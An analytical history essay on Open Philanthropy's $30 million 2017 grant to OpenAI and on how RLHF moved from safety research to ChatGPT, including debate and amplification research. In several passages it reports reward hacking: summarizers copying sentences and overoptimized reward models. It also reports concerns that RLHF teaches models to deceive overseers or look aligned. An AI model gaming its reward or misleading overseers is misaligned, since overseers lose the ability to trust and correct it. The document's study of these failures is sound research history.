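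Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its relationship with OpenAI. It wanted to be close to one of the few organizations in industry that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Karnofsky explained the choice between them at a New York event in May 2017, according to a transcript published by GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator he had co-founded. He said he couldn't really fund Google's laboratories to work on safety, whereas OpenAI was "basically an industry non-profit". He hoped to change OpenAI's culture so that researchers would find safety as interesting and prestigious as their usual subjects.

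Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it made up $30 million of the roughly $40 million Open Philanthropy recommended for AI risk that year. Open Philanthropy justified the grant by arguing that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. This was an excellent forecast of OpenAI's importance, and few people outside the field would have made it in 2017.

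However, Open Philanthropy left a serious gap in its explanation by not discussing whether the grant might bring dangerous AI closer. It treated OpenAI's advances in capabilities only as a qualification for the grant, and added that general support would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. Anyone aiming at differential progress has to estimate how much a grant would advance both alignment and capabilities, but the published reasoning covers only alignment.

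Karnofsky's approach to giving may help explain this. At the New York event he described "hits-based giving", in which a philanthropist might make ten big bets, see nine fail miserably and still do very well because of the tenth. He compared it to venture capital. Unlike a failed investment, though, a grant that speeds up a dangerous technology can do far more harm than the loss of the money. Someone in the audience asked about bets that could make things significantly worse. Karnofsky answered that a funder who refused all such risks would lose many of its best opportunities, and that Open Philanthropy guarded against harm by doing more homework than anyone else and acting honourably.

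His example of homework came from criminal justice, where his colleague David Roodman had spent about a year checking whether imprisoning fewer people would increase crime. Open Philanthropy published Roodman's report, but nothing comparable on whether funding OpenAI would speed up AI.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also said that it had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which AI organizations mattered most. Amodei and Christiano were right about OpenAI's importance and may have been right about the rest, but disclosing the ties did not give Open Philanthropy an independent opinion.

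### Hoffman's criticism and its reception

Ben Hoffman, a rationalist blogger (not the investor Reid Hoffman), attacked both OpenAI and the grant in the spring of 2017. Hoffman (2017) argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that if OpenAI and DeepMind were doing research that led towards superintelligence, OpenAI's existence made a race more likely. DeepMind on its own, with a comfortable lead, could have stopped to check its work, but two close rivals would each trust themselves more than the other and might skip safety steps to reach superintelligence first. OpenAI's published results would also help others, some of them less careful, to catch up.

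Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would be a distraction, absorbing money, talent and much of Karnofsky's time that could have gone to groups working directly on long-term alignment, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Events have favoured the possibility he thought less likely, but his conclusion didn't depend on which one was true.

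Hoffman wrote that he had discussed OpenAI with many people in the AI risk community. They often tried to construct a case for it, but he found nobody willing to say that they personally thought OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. His acquaintances were not a random sample, but if he was even roughly right, doubts were common among people who knew the subject well, and the community's largest funder made the grant anyway.

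Some people thought $30 million was a cheap price for the board seat, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have. In his second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) took the low price as a warning. If OpenAI wasn't getting a meaningful amount of money for the seat, he argued, it must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was also 60 times the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy had given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the year before.

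One reader objected, asking why OpenAI would need anyone's blessing when it had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so $30 million might matter a lot in the short term. A third had never met anyone who took the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was more worried about newcomers a year later, who would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume that the experts approved. He said the money either let OpenAI grow substantially, which was bad if OpenAI increased risk, or did not, in which case OpenAI was mostly gaining another kind of support.

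That is a good dilemma, but most of his readers didn't engage with it for long. On LessWrong, an early commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* mentioned knowing a machine learning researcher who was less afraid of superintelligence than of rationalists murdering him. Much of the discussion then turned to death threats and whether researchers saw safety advocates as cranks. Another commenter thought Musk had too much status for people to feel comfortable telling him he was wrong. Readers of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* spent much of their discussion on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deserved more money.

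The grant continued. In August 2020, LessWrong users asked whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase existential risk, and in October 2021 they asked how to deal with the organization. Both discussions linked to Hoffman's post.

### How much difference the money made

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, reportedly a quarter of its functional expenses (program, administrative and fundraising costs), which puts its total spending at about $31.6 million. Each yearly grant payment of $10 million was about a third of that, and the whole grant would have covered roughly eleven months at the 2017 rate. The grant was only 3% of the billion dollars promised to OpenAI, but much of that money never arrived in the promised form. Musk gave $38 million, only about a quarter more than Open Philanthropy.

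Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's giving, gave the fullest defence of the grant, though he had an obvious interest in it. He answered questions on the EA Forum in late 2023 or early 2024, after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have needed to raise money again sooner, which would have brought forward the fundraising and the for-profit arm that came in 2019, or that the original donors might have given more. He hoped Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down, and was very sceptical that it had sped them up.

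He is right that the grant did not create OpenAI, which was already over a year old. But careful critics were comparing what happened with a scenario in which OpenAI had less money or had to accept worse terms from someone else.

One forum user illustrated their case by comparing research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw would cost $1 million and have a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract serious investment, so the chance of at least one success in *n* draws would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The grant would pay for 30 more draws, and how much they mattered would depend on how many OpenAI could have afforded anyway.

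| What OpenAI could spend without the grant | Chance of success without it | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 26% | 26 points |
| $95 million (three years at the 2017 rate) | 62% | 72% | 10 points |
| $300 million | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| $1 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | under 0.01 points |

The forum user invented the price and the odds, and accepted that the gain would be small if OpenAI had much more money available. Moskovitz called it a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, through many funding rounds, and raising money there took someone getting excited about the story, plus smaller milestones along the way. Without the grant, OpenAI would only have had to find another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going until it had a better model, rather than persuade someone to invest a billion straight away.

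If other donors would have replaced the $30 million in full, the grant paid for no extra draws. Full replacement seems at least as plausible as the ten-point gain in the table, since OpenAI had well-connected founders and attracted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. But Moskovitz's suggestion that the grant slowed OpenAI down is also doubtful. On the 2017 figures, the grant could have delayed the next fundraising by at most about eleven months, and probably less because costs were rising. A delay would also have given OpenAI time to produce better results to show investors, which would have helped it raise more.

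The money may have mattered less than the grant's implicit endorsement of OpenAI and the people it might have drawn there. In 2023 another EA Forum user worried mainly about these two effects, though they thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. The user guessed that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, but didn't think most of them were there because of the grant. If the grant accounted for 5% of that effect, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have brought powerful AI forward by nine days to about two months.

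The same user suggested that making the race 0.001% faster would be an amazingly good trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but admitted that the real speed-up was probably much larger. A critic thought even a 0.1% speed-up might do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was ready to change their mind given a decent counterargument. Over ten years, a 0.001% speed-up is about 53 minutes and a 0.1% speed-up is just under four days. People who differ this much on how to weigh speed against alignment can agree on every fact about the grant and still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

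Moskovitz's account of the negotiations also gives Hoffman some support. As Moskovitz remembered it, Altman's attitude was that OpenAI would love to have them but wouldn't mind a refusal. Moskovitz offered this as evidence that OpenAI had not been desperate for money. If it wasn't, the endorsement matters more to the argument, although Moskovitz thought board seats for major early backers were normal.

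The grant also had an opportunity cost. A critic later estimated that $30 million would have funded an organization like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or four years at its 2020 budget. But Open Philanthropy had enough money to fund both, so Karnofsky's time was probably the scarcer resource.

### What the board seat achieved

Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. After Musk left in February 2018, there were four. Karnofsky's seat gave him a substantial share of the votes and considerably more access than most outside advocates get.

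Little is known about what he did with it. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but added that legal reasons might limit what anyone could say. One forum user remembered Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, saying that the grant had led to good changes which a non-disclosure agreement kept her from describing. This may well be true, but the account is second-hand and lacks details, so outsiders can't weigh it against the possible harm.

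In March 2019, two years into the grant and with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, the largest known change to its governance in these years. Karnofsky's role in the decision is not public. The change mattered to Open Philanthropy's original reasoning because Karnofsky had chosen OpenAI partly for being a non-profit, and investors could now supply far more money than a philanthropist would.

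Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was still on it during the crisis of November 2023.

### The missing review

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it planned to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly at the end of the three-year term, when it would consider renewal. It would mainly ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI become one. These were the right questions, and Open Philanthropy had set a date for answering them, which few funders do.

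Open Philanthropy also showed that it could publish such a review. On 1 April 2017, within weeks of the OpenAI grant, it published a follow-up on its $1,186,000 contribution to the Future of Life Institute's research programme, which was one twenty-fifth the size of the OpenAI grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The follow-up covered what the involvement had achieved, which projects the money had funded and what lessons to draw.

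Nothing like it appeared for OpenAI. By the end of 2017, Open Philanthropy had completed an internal review of its AI grants, and Karnofsky said it might publish a summary later. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he reported internal reviews of its criminal justice and farm animal welfare work, which still had no public summaries. He also described plans for a team to check Open Philanthropy's impact more independently, and he did not mention OpenAI anywhere in the post.

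The three-year term ended in 2020, the natural time for the promised review, but Karnofsky again left OpenAI out of *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. By then, Open Philanthropy had finished one major case study of its impact and was working on several smaller ones. All were internal, and many were unsuitable for publication because they drew on frank conversations with grantees. A year later, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that Open Philanthropy had "temporarily deprioritized" impact evaluation because of staff changes and the search for new causes. He expected little progress on it in 2021.

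Open Philanthropy may have reviewed the grant carefully in private. Karnofsky had told the New York audience in 2017 that the organization no longer shared everything by default, because grantees and partners did not want it to and the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. That policy is reasonable for many grants, but it works badly for one that critics accuse of increasing the risk of catastrophe, because they cannot tell whether a careful review took place.

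In July 2022 someone asked on the EA Forum whether the promised review had ever come out. They had found nothing on Open Philanthropy's website and guessed from the absence of further grants that OpenAI had failed the test. The only reply suggested instead that another grant would have achieved less because OpenAI had much better sources of money after 2019. Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for letting the grant end, so its end can't count as a correction. Karnofsky's departure from the board can't count as one either, since the reason he gave was a conflict of interest.

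### Karnofsky's defence

In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, about six years after the grant, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he rejected the idea that OpenAI was a negative force, calling the question highly debatable. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place.

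He considered the grant a separate question, since much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. His overall verdict is slightly garbled. In a transcript that circulated on the EA Forum, he says he doesn't look back on it as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". The sentence makes more sense without the "doesn't", and the rest of his answer defends the grant, but one forum reader came away thinking he was very uncertain. He did say that some of Open Philanthropy's work had had unintended consequences, and that no philanthropist could entirely avoid this.

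His argument about OpenAI's replacement deserves some weight, because several companies wanted to build advanced AI by 2017, but it is weaker as a defence of the grant. If OpenAI would have existed without Open Philanthropy's money, as Moskovitz insists, then the grant can't be credited with OpenAI being better than the alternative. The case for the grant then depends on what the board seat changed, which neither man has described in any detail.

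As of December 2026, Open Philanthropy seems not to have published the yearly reviews or the promised renewal review, under its old name or its new one. Moskovitz's forum comments remain the most detailed public account of the grant by anyone responsible for it. He wrote them in reply to a stranger who asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its seat on OpenAI's board.

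## 2017 to 2022: human feedback goes from safety research to ChatGPT

In June 2017, three months after Open Philanthropy's grant, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their first paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method came out of safety research, and its leading developer was Open Philanthropy's adviser Paul Christiano. Five and a half years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

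### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, called a reward. In a video game, the reward can be the points. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a reward.

People start by comparing pairs of outputs and picking the better one. A separate AI model, the reward model, then learns to score outputs so that its scores predict these choices. If outputs A and B get scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

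P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the higher-rated one wins.

The model that produces the outputs then trains to raise its score, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Its reward for an output is

reward = *r* − β × log(π / ρ)

where π is the probability that the model now gives that output, ρ is the probability that it would have given it at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training tends to find strange outputs that the reward model overrates because people never compared anything like them.

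Suppose a model initially answers a question with A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and the reward model gives A two points and B one. The formula then predicts that people prefer A about 73% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) states that perfect training would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

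| Strength of the penalty (β) | Model gives A | Model gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.04% |

With the weakest penalty, the model almost never gives B, although more than a quarter of people would prefer it. Real training usually stops short of this limit, but 0.1 is a realistic setting, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries.

### Why safety researchers wanted it

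In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on the method from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was for people, perhaps with help from AI, to evaluate what a system does and train it to do more of what they rate highly. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can misjudge the consequences of an action and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm faster than anyone could respond.

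Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for mundane reasons, so they had little interest in how it might fail later. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start improving it, and he had two improvements in mind.

In debate, two AI systems each answer a question and take turns arguing before a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, which would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

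*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving these to copies of an AI assistant and combining the results. The assistant then learns to produce the combined answer on its own, so the person and the improved copies can take on harder questions.

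Debate and amplification both need something like RLHF. People have too little time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed having a reward model judge most of them. The researchers working on amplification suspected that many of its important uses would involve learning a reward from a person and AI assistants working together.

The first tests were tiny. In the debate experiment, two agents took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, which was a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The amplification experiment used five artificial puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the person's place. The researchers acknowledged that this didn't test whether people could split up real tasks. Testing that would take an AI system that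 could handle ordinary language and learn from human judgement, which OpenAI didn't have in 2018.

Christiano gave other reasons too. He thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that the safety community took some weak theoretical arguments too seriously. He also wanted alignment researchers to get practice at making complicated ideas work. Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated, but Christiano thought Yudkowsky didn't have much experience of getting things to work.

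Christiano gave this account after ChatGPT's release, when he was answering critics, so hindsight could have influenced it. But the two 2018 papers show that the harder methods were part of the plan early on. The plan also assumed there was time for it. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he saw about a 25% chance of AI greatly speeding up most human work within 20 years, and about 50% within 40. On those estimates, spending several years on the basic method first was reasonable.

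### From backflips to summaries

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings for years before OpenAI tried it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for modern neural networks by cutting the amount of human feedback needed roughly a thousandfold. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, Christiano's manager, were co-authors. Christiano had considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei convinced him that using real people from the start would be more compelling.

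Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair, usually within five seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, a system trained on 700 of these comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback did better than the standard method because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level.

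The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time. Their cost estimate for the Atari games was a good answer to people who thought human feedback was too expensive. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 in labour, against $25 for computing.

The same paper reports that when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up endless rallies. They concluded that people needed to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changed.

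Applying human feedback to language models took longer. Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford built a prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, convinced that language models were the most important place to try RLHF and then debate, and he started a larger team in 2018. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for running and scaling language models, in parallel with OpenAI's work on GPT-2.

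Its first results appeared in September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They used only 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's at least 86% of the time.

Summaries went less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The trained models became "smart copiers", as the researchers called them, lifting whole sentences from the text. In their summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences were copied. Contractors still preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news articles and 96% of the time for Reddit posts. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The models had therefore learned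 to do what the contractors rewarded, which wasn't what the researchers wanted. This was a small, harmless example of the problem that debate and amplification were supposed to solve.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and monitored their contractors much more closely. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, but after adjusting for this, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

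The researchers also deliberately pushed the training too far. Summaries improved at first, then got worse while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The experiment compared human feedback with imitation on unequal budgets. The feedback had taken thousands of hours of contractors' time, and the researchers couldn't afford to spend as much on high-quality written examples for the imitating model, so the experiment can't show how well imitation would have done with the same budget. This matters to the later argument, because some of RLHF's defenders say that imitation would have made products nearly as good.

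### The method reaches customers

By the end of 2020, RLHF was close to being usable in products. Christiano had taken over the team after Irving left for DeepMind, and he writes that the summarization work improved the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike succeeded him.

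Two projects from 2021 were still close to the original plan. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) combined RLHF with splitting a task into parts, as in amplification. A model summarized short sections of a novel, then summarized the summaries until it had covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the novel. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

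In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues taught GPT-3 to search the web and cite sources, so that people could check its answers more easily. Christiano and the researcher Beth Barnes had suggested the project. People preferred the model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69%. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning.

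Safety research and product development are hard to separate in WebGPT. Checking sources is a problem for human oversight, and a model that searches the web and cites what it finds is also a more useful product. Nakano and colleagues recognized that their approach rewarded sources that people found convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence, and suggested debate as a possible remedy. They thought live web access was very low-risk for a model that could only search and follow links, but wanted developers to face a heavier burden of proof as models became more capable.

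The clearest commercial result was InstructGPT, in March 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to do what users asked, mostly using requests typed by OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts, four to nine at a time. Ranking was an efficient use of their reading time, since a set of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

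The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the given text.

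The human-written examples accounted for some of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3. A 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate them was already better than GPT-3, but the contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to it about 73% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because InstructGPT had more human data to learn from. Anthropic's first paper on assistants, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had also found that learning from ranked preferences did much better than imitation. The two results make it doubtful that imitation alone would have done as well, at least with the data OpenAI had.

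The final round of training for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, improving the alignment of existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They were pleased that their alignment method reduced performance on other tasks so little, because developers may not adopt a method that makes their models worse.

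That is a reasonable thing to want from a safety method, but it also improves the product. InstructGPT advanced alignment in the everyday sense of doing what a customer wants, and it made language models much easier to sell. It did less for the problem that ultimately worried Christiano. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they weren't directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They considered their models' greatest limitation to be that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. For example, when told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3.

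Other laboratories built similar systems. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), published in April, used people's preferences for both helpful and harmless answers. The paper gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether such training damages a large model's capabilities. In September, DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduced Sparrow, a conversational model that could search Google and show users the evidence. By the autumn of 2022, at least three leading laboratories had assistants trained on human judgements, but most of the public had never used one.

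OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. The model was trained in much the same way as InstructGPT, but on conversations. A few days earlier, OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF, to software developers. The previous version, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitating the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Comparing the two versions should help to show what reinforcement learning added, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. A central dispute early the next year was how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much came from being free and convenient to use.

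### Where the plan slipped

Christiano had planned to get RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a first version of amplification around the end of that year. He now says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Counting from mid-2017, RLHF on language models would then take two and a half years instead of one, and amplification almost four years instead of eighteen months. This fits the language paper of September 2019 and, more loosely, the book summaries of September 2021.

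A mistake about scale did more damage to the plan. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and task-splitting to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude". Outsiders usually put Curie at about 7 billion parameters, so a model a hundred times larger would have about 700 billion, four times as many as the largest GPT-3. On that estimate, no amount of effort in 2018 or 2019 would have made the planned methods work well, because large enough models didn't exist.

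Christiano said the most compelling argument against the RLHF work having had much impact was that most of the follow-up had worked poorly with GPT-3 and only started working with later models. By that argument, researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models.

This concession is significant because the main reason for developing RLHF early was to get a head start on the harder methods. The safety community got less from that head start than it had hoped, while the commercial benefits arrived almost as soon as OpenAI tried the method on customers' requests. Some of Christiano's other reasons held up. Researchers learned how reward models fail, from the copied sentences and the overtrained summaries, and they gained practical experience with large models. Christiano still supports the decision to develop RLHF.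 The argument for harm that he takes most seriously is that safety-minded people helped to train language models at all, which he considers separate from RLHF.

### The first doubts about its effect on risk

RLHF's developers were open about its technical faults from the start, but they wrote much less about whether developing it might make the world more dangerous. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues discussed several possible harms, including manipulative or toxic text and large-scale unemployment. They did not mention that better products might draw more money into AI and lead to dangerous systems sooner. Open Philanthropy had also left this possibility out of its public case for the OpenAI grant.

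People were discussing it privately soon afterwards. In January 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented on Christiano's post that he had argued about RLHF with a number of people over the previous two years. Those arguments therefore took place in 2021 and 2022, at least three and a half years after the 2017 paper but mostly before ChatGPT. Habryka had been saying that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. By his account, whether people thought the work was good or bad depended mainly on whether they believed this.

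As Habryka remembered it, Christiano had thought such a large commercial effect quite unlikely, because researchers who cared mainly about capabilities would already have been working on RLHF if it were holding products back. Habryka said he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that his team had done it before it was a big deal commercially.

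The argument that others would have noticed is weaker than it sounds, because in 2020 only a few organizations had language models good enough to sell. InstructGPT provided a fairly direct test in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and the result favoured Habryka. OpenAI's researchers reported, in a paper anyone in the safety community could have read, that this kind of training was worth more to customers than a hundredfold increase in size.

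Habryka thought some of his exchanges with Christiano were online, so the first public objection may date from 2021 or 2022. If so, it attracted little notice. Hoffman, by contrast, had posted against OpenAI within weeks of Open Philanthropy announcing its grant. Critics had much less reason to object to a training method for simulated robots than to a $30 million grant to an AI company.

### RLHF and its planned successors in 2026

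RLHF is now one of several stages in training a commercial language model. Developers still use preferences to shape a model's tone, its helpfulness and what it refuses to do, but people supply a smaller share of the judgements. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model does part of the human judge's work by comparing outputs against written principles. In 2023 Stanford researchers introduced direct preference optimization, which removes the need for a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula behind the table above to calculate the score from how far the model has moved from its starting point, so it can train the model directly on the comparisons.

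For mathematics and programming, developers have turned to rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 made this approach prominent, and much of the later progress in reasoning has come from it. It doesn't need human preferences, but it relies on reinforcement learning with large language models, which RLHF had helped make routine.

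Iterated amplification has had less direct influence. The book summaries remain its best-known test with a language model, and Christiano moved on to theoretical work. Using AI to help people judge AI did catch on, but usually without the step-by-step growth in ability that amplification was supposed to provide.

Debate has kept a more active following, and researchers have spent much of their effort repairing its theory. Irving and colleagues had illustrated it with a dispute over how many primes there are below a very large number. One debater states a count for the whole range and for each half, and the other says which half is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. This is easy for the judge, but an honest debater has to know the true count, which may take more computing than is feasible.

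*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed new rules to deal with this. Under these rules, the honest side can win with work that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side does exponentially more. Barnes had described another difficulty in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find. Irving and others were still working on this problem in 2025.

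By then Irving was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. He helped write *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) addressed what debate demands of the human judge, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came from a project with Australia's AI Safety Institute.

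Eight years after Irving and colleagues proposed debate, no leading company appears to rely on it to train its main models. They said from the beginning that its success would depend partly on how well people judge arguments, which mathematics can't settle. In October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* argued that people's biases undermine the method. Its experimental design kept a debater's facts and conclusion fixed and varied only the style of reasoning connecting them.

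## Late 2022 to 2023: the first open argument over RLHF's effect

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Oliver Habryka wrote a long list of his worries about AI and the AI safety community, starting with RLHF. He thought RLHF would make unaligned systems look aligned, so that people took the problem less seriously, and would lead to products that brought a lot of money into AI research. He also expected it to give more capable systems a strong incentive to deceive people. He published the list the next year in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. The list supports his later recollection that he had objected to RLHF before ChatGPT's success.

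In the last week of January 2023, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which answered the main arguments that this research had done harm. Ngo later complained that the original version didn't even mention ChatGPT. Habryka commented on the post that he was "very confused" to see anyone call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He, Christiano and other readers then tried to work out how much difference RLHF had made.

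### Christiano's replies to the critics

Some critics argued that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well and that other tricks could fix the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought that plenty of people would have developed it by then anyway. He also thought safety researchers were too few, and too little focused on speeding up AI, for the side effects of their work to make up much of total progress.

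More generally, he thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might suit someone who wants lower taxes, but it doesn't reduce the harm taxes cause.

Critics also said that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid answers that look bad, and some bad answers look fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and can also deliberately train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He said this should produce realistic cases of a model misleading its overseer, which he particularly wanted people to study. He also doubted that RLHF would create a harmful false sense of security. He thought that companies without it would adopt it later or patch superficial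 problems some other way, rather than look for deeper solutions.

These are good replies as far as researchers are concerned. But Habryka's list also covered executives and the public, who mostly see the finished product. He feared that they would trust an AI because it talked in a way people associate with safety. A researcher's ability to train a worse-behaved model in the laboratory does little to prevent that misplaced trust.

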